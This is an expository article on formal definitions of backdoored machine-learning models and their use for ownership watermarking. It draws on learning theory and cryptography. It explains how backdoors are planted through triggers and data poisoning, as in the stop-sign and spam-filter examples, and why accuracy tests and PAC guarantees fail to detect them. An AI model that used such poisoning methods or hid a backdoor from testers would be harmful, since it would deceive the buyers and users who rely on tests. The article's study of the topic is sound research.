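# Formal definitions of backdoored machine-learning models and their use in watermarking

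## What a backdoor is and why an owner might want one

A backdoored machine-learning model gives correct answers on ordinary inputs and chosen wrong answers on a secret set of inputs. The person who trained the model knows these inputs, but its ordinary users do not. Researchers at first treated such models mainly as a threat. Then Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed that an owner could plant a backdoor in a model and later use it as evidence that a copy of the model is theirs. To argue for this, they needed an exact definition of a backdoor, which they built from ideas in computational learning theory and cryptography.

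In an example from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a customer pays someone else to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. The customer specifies the architecture (the number and size of the network's layers), receives the weights, and checks the network's accuracy on labelled examples that the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer wants the network to pass this check, but also wants to control its answer whenever a chosen mark, called the trigger, appears in the input.

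Their first test used images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images. In one version, the network was trained to label every marked digit as the next one up, so that a marked 3 came out as a 4. The backdoored network got 0.48% of ordinary images wrong, compared with 0.50% for a network of the same architecture trained without the backdoor, so a customer comparing the two on ordinary images would have had no reason to reject the backdoored one. On marked images, the backdoored network gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

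Gu and colleagues then moved to photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honestly trained network. Its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a customer checking class by class might have noticed. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

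Part of the backdoor's effect remained after retraining. The researchers took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its last layers using only clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting network classified 61.6% of marked signs correctly, compared with 70.2% for a network retrained the same way from one without a backdoor.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are small alterations to an input that make a model err. The journal version of *BadNets* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) explains that an adversarial example exploits an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor requires someone to have tampered with the model itself. Since someone has to insert a backdoor, a model's owner can insert one for their own purposes.

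### The owner's problem

Training a good model takes expertise, data and a great deal of computing, so a company that has one may want to sell it. The buyer can then copy it, pass it on or resell it. If the company later finds a model it suspects is such a copy, it needs a way to convince a third party that the model is its own.

Adi and colleagues rule out proving ownership with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights, because a buyer can fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that they no longer match the fingerprint, while the model still classifies as well as before. The owner may also be unable to get the weights, since someone who runs a stolen model as an online service reveals only its answers. And the owner may have to prove ownership more than once, so a proof that loses its credibility after one use is of little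 use.

A backdoor fits these requirements well. The owner trains the model to give chosen wrong labels on a secret list of inputs, later sends those inputs to the suspect model, and compares its answers with the list. An independently trained model should not reproduce those labels. Suppose the owner picks each label at random from ten, and an unrelated model matches each one with probability one in ten, independently of the others. Then it matches all the labels on a list of 20 with probability one in 10^20. This backdoor differs slightly from the one in the traffic-sign test, where the trigger was a property that any photograph could acquire. Adi and colleagues use a set of particular inputs, the trigger set T, and a wrong label for each.

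This scheme is open to two attacks. A thief who knows about the backdoor may try to remove it by further training. A stranger may also falsely claim to own a model by collecting some of its mistakes, which every imperfect model makes, and presenting them as a secret list. Whether the scheme withstands these attacks depends on how accurate the thief's altered model must remain, how much computation the thief is allowed, and how small the chance of a successful attack must be for the owner to accept it. The measure of accuracy comes from learning theory, and the other two measures come from cryptography.

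### Learning from random examples

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave the account of learning on which the later definitions build. His learner is an algorithm that must learn a rule without seeing it. It receives random examples, which may come from any distribution, and may also have access to an oracle, a routine that takes an input and outputs whether the rule holds for it. Valiant required the learner to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. He allowed it to be slightly wrong and occasionally to fail altogether. This is usually called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

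*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the modern definition, which ignores running time. Inputs x come from a fixed distribution P that the learner does not know. A function f gives each input its correct label, 0 or 1. The learner chooses a rule h from a hypothesis class H, the set of rules available to it. For a neural network, H contains every function that the architecture can compute with some choice of weights. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) when x comes from P.

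The class H is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm that, given enough independent random examples, returns a rule that has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same algorithm must work for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution P, and every f that some rule in H matches without error. The number of examples it needs may depend on ε and δ but not on P or f.

The failure probability δ allows for the small chance of a very unrepresentative sample, such as one in which the same input appears repeatedly. The error ε allows for details of P that are too rare to show up in a finite sample, even a representative one.

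A model with a backdoor can still have error at most ε, because the error is an average over P and inputs that P almost never produces barely affect it. If all the triggers together have probability one in a million, being wrong on every one of them adds at most 0.000001 to the model's error, and a tester who draws 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of drawing a trigger. In the digit example, the tester's chance was zero because no ordinary image had a bright pixel in that corner.

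How many examples are enough? For a finite class, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, give a short proof. Take a bad rule, one whose error exceeds ε. It agrees with a single random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with the whole sample is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This is no larger than δ as soon as

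m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, an algorithm can return any rule in H that fits all of them, and the PAC guarantee holds.

For a class of 2^20 rules (about a million) with ε = δ = 0.01, ln|H| is 13.863 and ln(1/δ) is 4.605. Dividing their sum, 18.468, by ε and rounding up gives 1,847 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 examples, and cutting the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds about 461, but halving the permitted error doubles the total to 3,694.

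The calculation limits how often the returned rule errs, but not which inputs make up the remaining 1%. Whoever controls the training can try to choose those inputs.

### VC dimension

The bound above is useless for an infinite class, and many natural classes are infinite. For these classes, the important quantity is the number of different labellings they can produce on a few points. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those points, some rule in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

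Thresholds on a line are the simplest example. A threshold rule labels every point below some number a with 1 and every other point with 0. A single point can get either label, depending on a. But given two points, no threshold rule labels the left one 0 and the right one 1, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1.

An interval rule labels the points inside some interval 1 and the points outside it 0. An interval can contain both of two points, neither, or either one alone, so interval rules shatter the pair. With three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension of interval rules is 2.

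That impossible labelling, 1, 0, 1, is in effect a small backdoor, an interval that is correct nearly everywhere with an exception planted in the middle. To represent it, a learner needs the union of two intervals rather than a single one. Blumer and colleagues show that allowing unions of up to s intervals raises the VC dimension to 2s. Making room for exceptions therefore requires a richer class than the task would need without them.

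A class of 0-or-1 rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as Blumer and colleagues prove under a mild technical condition. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. An infinite class can still be learnable. There are infinitely many thresholds, yet by a bound in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 530 examples are enough to learn one with ε = δ = 0.01, fewer than the general bound requires for a million rules. The same textbook describes a family of sine-wave rules with one parameter and infinite VC dimension, so the number of weights in a network is at best a rough guide to what it can memorise.

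### Security as a game

Learning theory studies what an algorithm can achieve on random data, but a model's owner has to plan for a thief who picks whatever strategy works best. Valiant noticed a link between learning theory and cryptography. If an encryption function stays secure even when an attacker can see its output on inputs they choose, then no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples and queries, although it is easy to compute.

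Cryptographers define security with a game between a challenger, who follows fixed rules, and an adversary, who may follow any efficient strategy. Wu's *Cryptographic Definitions* gives a compact example for pseudorandom generators, which are functions that stretch a short random string into a longer one. The challenger either runs the generator on a random seed or draws a truly random string of the same length as the generator's output, then gives the result to the adversary, who answers 0 or 1. The adversary's advantage is the difference between the probabilities of answering 1 in the two cases. The generator is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage.

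Other games have an outright winner. In Adi and colleagues' removal game, the challenger gives the adversary a marked model, and the adversary wins by returning an equally accurate model that fails the owner's test. Every efficient adversary's chance of winning must be negligible.

Both "efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, a whole number. A larger n gives more security but makes keys longer and computation slower. An efficient algorithm is a randomised algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n. A function of n is negligible if, for every positive c, it eventually drops below 1/n^c. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, list 2^(−n) and n^(−log n) as negligible. The function 1/n^100 is not negligible, because it never drops below 1/n^101.

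The standard is this strict so that an adversary can't defeat it by repetition. Even over polynomially many attempts, a negligible chance of success stays negligible. The PAC tolerances are much looser. A learner with δ = 0.01 can fail one time in a hundred, and an adversary who could forge a proof of ownership that often could keep trying until a forgery succeeded.

Boneh and Shoup acknowledge that these definitions, which describe what happens as n grows without limit, capture the intuition only crudely. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps counts as efficient, though nobody could run it. Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers working for ten years as a practical limit. A stolen neural network has one fixed size, so a theorem about all large n does not by itself establish how many hours of computing would remove the mark from that network.

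### What the adversary can see

A game must also specify what the adversary can see. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) describes a threat model as the adversary's capabilities and a goal, and defines backdoor detection at two levels of access. Black-box access lets someone send inputs to the model and see its answers, while white-box access provides the model's full description, including the architecture and every weight.

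Black-box tests on ordinary images revealed nothing wrong with the digit networks. But when Gu and colleagues looked at the weights, they saw that some of the filters in the first layer, the small patterns that a network compares with each patch of an image, had become dedicated trigger detectors. In the traffic-sign networks they found no such filters, only groups of neurons in deeper layers that became active when the trigger was present. They found those neurons by comparing the network's activity on images with and without the trigger. A suspicious customer could not make this comparison, because they would not have images with the trigger.

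In an ownership dispute, the thief has more access to the suspect model than the owner does. The owner may have only black-box access, so the test has to work from the model's answers alone. The thief has the weights and can inspect, fine-tune or prune them before putting the model online.

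## Training, classification and the backdoored model

Adi and colleagues first define a model and when its answers are correct, then define a backdoored model. They start with the set of possible inputs, written D. Each input is a binary string, which in their example encodes an image n pixels wide and n pixels high, where n is the security parameter. D has on the order of 2^n members (about 10^30 when n = 100), so no efficient algorithm can go through them all.

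L is the set of labels. A model trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection sorts small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. For this model, L contains the ten class names and one extra symbol, ⊥, which means "undefined". A picture of television static belongs to D because it is an arrangement of pixels like any other, but its label is ⊥ because it shows nothing from the ten classes.

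The ground-truth function f assigns every input in D its correct label in L and is meant to model how a person would label the inputs. The subset D̄ contains the meaningful inputs, which are those with a real label (f(x) ≠ ⊥).

Because f gives each input a single label, the definition suits tasks with one right answer. Some tasks have several, as when a theorem has more than one proof. For these, *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives each input a set of correct labels and counts a prediction as wrong only if it falls outside the set. A backdoor for such a task would need labels from outside the set.

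Algorithms learn about f through an oracle, written O^f, which takes any input x and returns f(x). When a company trains a real model, a set of labelled examples serves as the oracle. Valiant's learner could also consult an oracle, which he suggested might be a human expert or a database of past observations.

Training and using a model are two separate algorithms:

- Train(O^f) is an efficient randomised algorithm that consults the oracle and outputs a model M, a string of bits whose length is polynomial in n. For a neural network, M would contain the weights.
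- Classify(M, x) is an efficient algorithm without randomness that runs the model M on an input x and outputs a label other than ⊥.

Train can query the oracle on only polynomially many of the roughly 2^n possible inputs, so it can't collect and store every answer. Classify always gives the same answer for the same model and input. It must also give every input a label, so it has to label the television static as an animal or a vehicle.

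### Two readings of ε-accuracy

Adi and colleagues call the pair (Train, Classify) ε-accurate if

Pr[ f(x) ≠ Classify(M, x) | x ∈ D̄ ] ≤ ε,

and they take this probability over the random choices that Train makes. For a neural network, these choices include the random initial weights and the random order of the training examples. Answers on inputs outside D̄ don't count, because no answer there is correct.

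The definition can be read in two ways because its formula conditions on x being in D̄, as if x were random, but Adi and colleagues mention only the randomness of Train. On the per-input reading, x is any fixed meaningful input, and Train produces a model that misclassifies x with probability at most ε. On the averaged reading, x is a random member of D̄, and ε limits the error averaged over inputs and training runs.

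The per-input reading is stricter, because an error limit that holds for every input also holds on average, but it can hold on average and still fail for some inputs. Suppose Train always produces models that misclassify the same 1% of inputs and classify the rest correctly. Train is then 0.01-accurate on the averaged reading, but on the per-input reading it is not ε-accurate for any ε below 1, because every run produces a model that misclassifies those inputs.

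Real networks show a similar gap between average and per-input accuracy. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. On average, the networks classified 94.42% of the test images correctly, but only 36.2% of the networks were right about one particular image, and 60.7% about another. If the test images stand in for D̄, this training procedure is 0.056-accurate on the averaged reading. On the per-input reading, the first of those two images requires ε to be at least 0.638.

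The rest of Adi and colleagues' construction fits the averaged reading, since its later conditions apply to one fixed model and a random input. But Adi and colleagues never say which reading they intend, and *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which adopts their definitions, repeats the wording.

An owner sells one model, whose error may be higher than the average over training runs. Markov's inequality limits how often it can be much higher. Suppose the average error is 0.01. If Train produced a model with error above 0.1 in more than one run out of ten, those runs alone would contribute more than 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the average, which contradicts the assumption. So the model has error at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.9.

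Hanneke and colleagues state the general rule that if the average error is at most ε × δ, then the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Conversely, a model whose error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ has average error at most ε + δ. The two conversions are asymmetric. A guarantee of error at most 0.01 with probability 0.99 implies an average error of at most 0.02, but deriving that guarantee from Markov's inequality requires an average error of at most 0.0001.

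Markov's inequality allows for the worst possible spread between runs, but ordinary training varies much less. Across Jordan's 60,000 full-length runs, accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Most of that spread came from the limited size of the test set. Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy on the underlying distribution was about 20 times smaller. He found exceptions, including the unstable fine-tuning of BERT-Large, a large language model. When a training procedure is stable, then, the average error is a good guide to the error of any one model.

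### How this differs from PAC learning

The missing δ is probably the least important difference between ε-accuracy and PAC learning, since Markov's inequality can supply a δ if the error bound is loosened. Valiant didn't have a separate δ either. He used a single number h and required the learner's error to be at most 1/h with probability at least 1 − 1/h, though he remarked that two independent parameters would be more precise.

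The oracle matters more, because Train may query it on any input, whereas a learner in the standard PAC model receives only random examples. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes how much such queries can help. For a rule on n-bit strings that depends on only k of the bits, no known general method using random examples alone is much faster than trying every choice of k bits, which takes around n^k steps. A learner that can make queries can find the relevant bits by binary search, changing some of the bits and checking whether the label changes, and needs only time polynomial in n and 2^k.

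A PAC learner has a supply of typical inputs, which Train lacks. If Train knew nothing about photographs and queried the oracle with random strings of pixels, nearly all of them would be static, and the oracle would return ⊥ for those. Valiant saw this problem and pointed out that if a rule holds for only one input, a learner without typical examples has to search through exponentially many inputs to find that input, unless it has a more powerful oracle. Applying the 2018 definition therefore requires assuming that Train already knows roughly where the meaningful inputs are. In practice, the training set provides this knowledge.

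PAC learning also requires the learner to succeed for every distribution P over inputs because, as Servedio explains, a learner may have little information about the setting in which it has to work. Adi and colleagues have no P, and when they write a probability over x in D̄, the usual convention in cryptography is that every member of D̄ is equally likely. This is convenient for proofs but a little odd for images, because the photographs people take may be a tiny share of all the pixel arrangements a person could label. A model could then be wrong about all of those photographs and still be ε-accurate.

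The PAC model and the 2018 definition also differ in what the learner knows about f. In the PAC model, f belongs to a class of rules that the learner knows in advance. Servedio notes that learning is hopeless without some regularity of this kind. If a coin toss determined each label, no sample would help to predict the next label. The 2018 definition doesn't place f in a known class. It assumes that an accurate Train exists for f, whereas a PAC theorem would prove it. This suits neural networks, because their owners can measure a model's accuracy on test data but usually can't write down a class that contains the ground truth.

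### What a model does with meaningless inputs

Learning theory has its own version of ⊥. Hanneke and colleagues allow a rule to be undefined on some inputs, and then require the data to come only from inputs where it is defined. What the learner's predictor outputs elsewhere has no bearing on its error. Adi and colleagues go further and assume something about those outputs. For every input x outside D̄ and every label i, they assume that

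Pr[ Classify(M, x) = i ] = 1/|L|,

where the probability is again over the randomness of Train. (Since Classify never outputs ⊥, the formula only adds up if |L| counts just the real labels.) With ten classes, a given picture of static should come out as a frog in about a tenth of all training runs and as a truck in another tenth.

The assumption is useful to the owner because, if the triggers are meaningless images, it implies that an unrelated model has a one-in-ten chance of matching a given label.

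However, this assumption is often wrong for real networks. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) reports that a network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes labelled nearly all images of random noise as "bird", although the researchers had expected the noise to spread over the classes. They got the same result when they retrained the network from different random initial weights and when they tried other architectures. The retraining results bear directly on the assumption, because its probability is taken over repeated training. A second network, trained only to tell cats from dogs, classified all the noise as "cat".

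*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives a possible explanation. Across eight image and text datasets, networks' outputs tended towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed internal constants came to dominate the output.

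If the ten classes are equally common in the training data, a network's output on static tends to drift towards a probability of one tenth for each class. Classify then turns those nearly equal probabilities into one label, normally the most probable. If the network's fixed constants make "bird" even slightly more probable than the other classes, every picture of static may come out as "bird", so the drift doesn't necessarily support the random-label assumption. Kang and colleagues also found inputs that don't follow the pattern, including adversarial ones.

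Adi and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the assumption, but would look much the same if it were false. The team collected 100 abstract images and assigned each a class at random. A CIFAR-10 network with no watermark matched 7 of the 100 labels, compared with the 10 expected by chance. A network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, matched 1, the number expected by chance. But a network that classified every abstract image as a bird would also match about 10 of 100 labels drawn at random from ten classes, because about 10 of the labels would be "bird".

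If the owner chooses the trigger labels at random and independently of any model, an unrelated model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each label, however it classifies static. The owner therefore doesn't need to assume that models behave randomly. That assumption is harder to avoid when someone else chooses the labels. A person who knows that networks tend to classify static as birds can label every picture "bird", and unrelated models will then tend to match those labels.

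### The backdoor and its two conditions

A backdoor b has two parts. The trigger set T is a subset of D, and the labelling function T_L assigns each trigger a label other than ⊥ that differs from its true label:

b = (T, T_L), with T_L(x) ≠ f(x) for every x in T.

A trigger can be a photograph of a frog with the label "truck", or an abstract image with any real label. The true label of an abstract image is ⊥, which T_L never uses, so any label T_L gives it differs from the true one. For example, one trigger in Adi and colleagues' experiments was an abstract image with the label "automobile", which counts as wrong only because no real label would be right.

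The algorithm Backdoor(O^f, b, M) takes the oracle, the backdoor and a model M, and outputs a new model M̂. Adi and colleagues call M̂ backdoored if it meets two conditions. It must be accurate on the meaningful inputs outside the trigger set:

Pr_{x ∈ D̄∖T} [ f(x) ≠ Classify(M̂, x) ] ≤ ε.

And it must give the chosen labels on the triggers:

Pr_{x ∈ T} [ T_L(x) ≠ Classify(M̂, x) ] ≤ ε.

Here x is random and M̂ is fixed, so these conditions describe one particular model, whereas ε-accuracy described a training procedure.

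The same ε bounds the error rate on D̄ and on the trigger set, but it allows far more errors on D̄. D̄ is so large that an error rate of 0.01 can mean millions of wrong answers. The trigger set is much smaller, so with 100 triggers and ε = 0.01, the model can give only one trigger a label other than the chosen one. With 20 triggers it must label all of them as chosen, since one error would be a rate of 0.05.

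The choice of triggers also determines whether the backdoor reduces accuracy. If the triggers are photographs of frogs and trucks, M̂ misclassifies them, which adds to its error on D̄. If they are all abstract images, D̄∖T equals D̄, so M̂ must be as accurate on meaningful inputs as the definition requires of a model without a backdoor.

Backdoor can implant the backdoor in M, which is already trained, by continuing its training with the triggers included. Or it can train a new model from scratch on data that includes the triggers, and use M only as a benchmark for the new model's accuracy. Training from scratch usually takes longer, but this is no disadvantage to an owner who hasn't trained a model yet.

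The two conditions concern only the finished model, so they do not distinguish between these methods. In Adi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, both methods satisfied them about equally well. A network with no backdoor classified 93.42% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.65% for one with an implanted backdoor and 93.81% for one trained from scratch with the triggers. Both backdoored networks gave the chosen label on all 100 abstract images. Any practical difference between the methods must appear later, when somebody modifies the model.

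### Why an accuracy test misses the backdoor

Suppose there are 10^9 meaningful inputs and 100 of them are triggers. This is the less favourable case for hiding a backdoor, because every trigger has a true label that a tester could check. A buyer tests the model on 10,000 meaningful inputs chosen at random. Each has a probability of 100/10^9 = 10^(−7) of being a trigger, so the probability that the test includes at least one is

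1 − (1 − 10^(−7))^10,000 ≈ 0.001.

The buyer therefore sees no trigger in 999 out of 1,000 tests. The triggers also barely change the model's total error, adding at most 10^(−7) even if the model is wrong on all 100. For a model with 1% error, the result of a 10,000-input test varies by about 0.1 percentage points from one random test to the next, about 10,000 times as much as the backdoor adds. Adi and colleagues make the same argument for general n. With n triggers, the error rises by at most n divided by the number of inputs, which is negligible if the number of inputs grows faster than any polynomial in n.

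To have a 99% chance of including at least one trigger, a buyer would have to test about 46 million inputs. A model with 1% error makes around 460,000 ordinary mistakes on a test of that size, and the buyer couldn't tell these from the four or five caused by triggers. If the triggers are abstract images, a test on meaningful inputs can't include any.

A PAC guarantee for a single distribution does not rule out the backdoor, since an error of 10^(−7) is well within an allowance of 0.01. But the guarantee has to hold for every distribution P, which seems to offer some protection. Suppose a learner always plants the same 100 triggers, and P produces only those triggers. The learner's rule is then wrong every time, so the learner is not a PAC learner.

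A dishonest learner can get around this by looking at its own examples. Suppose it knows an honest method that achieves error at most 0.005 with probability at least 0.995. It runs that method, then draws another 1,060 random examples, and plants the backdoor only if none of them is a trigger. There are two cases:

- If the triggers together have probability above 0.005 under P, at least one of them turns up among the 1,060 examples with probability above 0.995. The learner then returns the honest rule.
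- If the triggers together have probability at most 0.005, planting the backdoor adds at most 0.005 to the error, which brings it to at most 0.01.

In both cases the error is at most 0.01 with probability at least 0.99, so the dishonest learner satisfies the PAC definition with ε = δ = 0.01. When the triggers are rare, as they are in any realistic use of the model, the learner almost always plants the backdoor. An ordinary PAC guarantee therefore doesn't exclude backdoors. The argument requires a learner that can output a rule with exceptions. Servedio's definition permits this, since the learner's rule may come from a larger class than f does, but a learner restricted to intervals, for example, cannot include them.

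To exclude backdoors on meaningful inputs, a guarantee would have to cover every input. Exact learning, a model from learning theory, provides such a guarantee. The learner proposes a rule h and asks whether it equals f everywhere. If it doesn't, the learner receives a counterexample, an input on which the two differ. Any trigger with a true label is a counterexample to a backdoored rule, so such a rule could never pass this test.

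Somebody has to be able to tell whether h equals f, which is difficult. The usual substitute, as Servedio describes it, is to compare h and f on roughly ln(1/δ)/ε random examples and accept h if they agree on all of them. Agreement only shows that the error is probably below ε, and the learner is again relying on the buyer's test. Servedio calls inputs that are too rare for a sample to rule out "corner cases", and a backdoor is a set of corner cases that somebody chose.

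### What the definition leaves open

Neither condition requires the backdoor to be hidden from someone who examines the model. An algorithm could leave M unchanged and attach a list of the triggers and their labels, with an instruction to check the list first. If Classify can run the resulting model, the model meets both conditions and agrees with T_L on every trigger. Yet anyone with white-box access could read the list and delete it. Adi and colleagues address deletion with persistency, a separate condition they add for watermarks.

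Later definitions also treat stealth as an addition to the basic requirements. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) minimally requires that the attack succeed on triggered inputs and that the model stay accurate on clean ones. It treats evading a defender who inspects the model's parameters as a further aim. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) likewise begins with backdoors that "may or may not be undetectable", but it uses a secret key instead of a list of triggers.

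Most research on backdoor attacks instead studies triggers like the yellow square, which works on any stop sign. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) gives the definition that is now usual for such attacks. It uses a single target label and a function τ, also called a patch function, that inserts the trigger into any input. The backdoored model should output the target label on τ(x) and remain accurate on x itself. The success rate is therefore an average over ordinary inputs altered by τ, whereas Adi and colleagues average over a fixed list of inputs.

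The yellow square is hard to fit into the 2018 definition by letting T contain every image that has the square in it. Backdoor receives b as an input and must finish in polynomial time, so it couldn't read a list of exponentially many images and would need a short rule for recognising them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) includes such a rule in its definition, as a verifier V that outputs 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. The 2018 definition also requires trigger labels to be wrong. If the target label is "speed limit", a speed-limit sign with a yellow square has to stay out of T, because the label is correct for that sign.

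Allowing large trigger sets would also expose a gap in the accuracy condition, which ignores every input in T. If T contained half of all meaningful inputs, a model could get that half wrong and still count as backdoored. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines a backdoored model as one that performs two tasks and switches to the second when a trigger is present. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov address the gap by saying that any triggers that occur among ordinary inputs should be a small subset of them, because the two tasks require different answers on those inputs and no model can give both. One of their examples is a model that classifies every review containing a certain name as positive. Nobody has to alter the review to trigger the backdoor, and the same is true of the triggers of Adi and colleagues, which are also complete inputs.

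For an owner who wants to prove something, the definition's most serious omission is that it doesn't specify who picks T or when. An honestly trained model with 1% error on 10^9 meaningful inputs makes 10^7 mistakes. If someone chooses 100 of those misclassified inputs as T and lets T_L be the wrong labels the model already gives them, both conditions hold, although nobody has tampered with the model. Even a model that made no mistakes on D̄ would qualify, because it has to give each abstract image some label, and 100 of those images and their labels could serve as T and T_L. Practically every accurate model therefore satisfies the two inequalities for some b, if they are treated only as conditions on a finished model.

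The order of events distinguishes a planted backdoor from a collection of existing answers. Backdoor takes b as an input, so b exists before M̂ does, though this order need not be detectable from M̂ itself. Other definitions explicitly limit the attacker. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) limits the fraction of the training set that the attacker may alter. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) draws the trigger at random instead of letting the attacker choose it. The draw happens after the original function is fixed and before the attacker chooses the backdoored one. The two functions agree almost everywhere but differ on the trigger, so without that order it would be hard in principle to tell which is the original.

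## How much spare capacity a backdoor needs

Adi and colleagues' definition leaves open whether a given kind of model has enough spare capacity for a backdoor. Interval rules, for example, cannot make an exception in the middle of an interval. Manoj and Blum (2021) define a measure of this capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* and prove that it determines whether an attacker can plant a backdoor.

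Manoj and Blum's attacker has less power than the dishonest trainer in the traffic-sign example. The learner is honest, and the attacker can only add examples to the training set, which is called data poisoning. In their spam-filter example, the attacker takes ordinary spam, inserts a special character, labels these emails "not spam" and adds them to the training data. The filter learns to associate the character with legitimate email, so the attacker can get most spam past it by inserting the same character.

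### The attack

The setting is PAC learning with labels +1 and −1, a ground-truth function f in the learner's hypothesis class H, and a distribution P of ordinary inputs. The learner uses empirical risk minimisation, meaning it returns a rule in H with the fewest errors on the training set.

The attacker inserts the trigger with a patch function chosen from a fixed family of permitted patches. The patch must leave an input's true label unchanged, so f(patch(x)) = f(x). For example, adding a special character to a spam email meets this condition because the email is still spam. Manoj and Blum also define patches that occasionally change the label, but their theorems require the condition to hold with probability 1 when x is drawn from P.

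The attacker chooses a patch, a target label t and a number m. They draw m random inputs whose true label is not t, patch them, label them t and add them to the clean examples. The attack succeeds if two conditions hold:

- Some rule in H fits the whole training set, clean and poisoned, without error.
- However many clean examples there are, the learner's rule h satisfies Pr[ h(patch(x)) = t | f(x) ≠ t ] ≥ 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

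There is no separate condition on ordinary accuracy. The rule h fits the clean examples, so with enough of them the usual PAC guarantee limits its error on ordinary inputs.

For example, suppose the ordinary inputs are the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the plane, and the class contains every linear rule that returns the sign of a weighted sum of the two coordinates. The true weights are (1, 0), so the label is the sign of the first coordinate. The patch adds (0, 3), which moves the negative point to (−1, 3), where its true label is still −1. The attacker adds this point to the training set with the label +1.

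The weights (1, 1) fit all the points. The clean points get sums of 1 and −1, as they should, and the patched point gets −1 + 3 = 2, so it is classified as positive. The clean data don't constrain the second weight, because the second coordinate of every clean point is zero. The attacker can therefore set that weight through the poisoned example. If the first weight is 1, any second weight above 1/3 works.

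### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum generalise the idea of a free weight. A class can memorize k irrelevant sets on top of f if there are k non-empty sets of inputs, no two of which overlap, such that for every way of assigning one label to each set, some rule in H

- gives every input in each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with f on ordinary inputs with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest such k. It resembles the VC dimension, except that the rules must also remain correct on the actual task. It can't exceed the VC dimension, because taking one point from each memorized set gives k points that the class shatters. Both 0 and the VC dimension are attainable. A class with only one rule has capacity 0. If every ordinary input is the origin in d-dimensional space and the class contains all linear rules without a constant term, the task doesn't constrain the weights,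 and the capacity equals the VC dimension, d. In the plane example, the VC dimension is 2 but the capacity is 1, because the task needs one weight and leaves the other free.

For attacks, capacity is counted only over sets that a permitted patch can produce. Each set contains the patched versions of all ordinary inputs whose true label is not t. Manoj and Blum prove that an attack is possible if this capacity is at least one. Some rule then labels the patched inputs t and still agrees with f on ordinary inputs, so it fits the whole training set. The learner may return a different rule, but that rule must also fit every poisoned example. Since the poisoned examples are a random sample of patched inputs, the PAC guarantee applies to those inputs too, and the learner's rule labels nearly all of them t. More generally, a capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its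 own patch and target label.

The paper also proves the converse, that an attack is impossible when the capacity is zero. Suppose an attack worked however small the permitted errors were. If the patched inputs had positive probability under P, mislabelling them would cause a fixed amount of error on ordinary inputs, and the learner's rule could not be as accurate as required. The patched inputs must therefore have probability zero. Both f and the attacker's rule are then correct on ordinary inputs, but they label the patched inputs differently. This means the class can memorize the set of patched inputs, so its capacity is at least one, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

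The capacity depends on the family of permitted patches. If the only patch in the plane example moved points half a unit to the right, the negative point would land on (−0.5, 0). Every linear rule that fits the clean data labels that point −1, so the capacity for this patch is zero and the attack fails.

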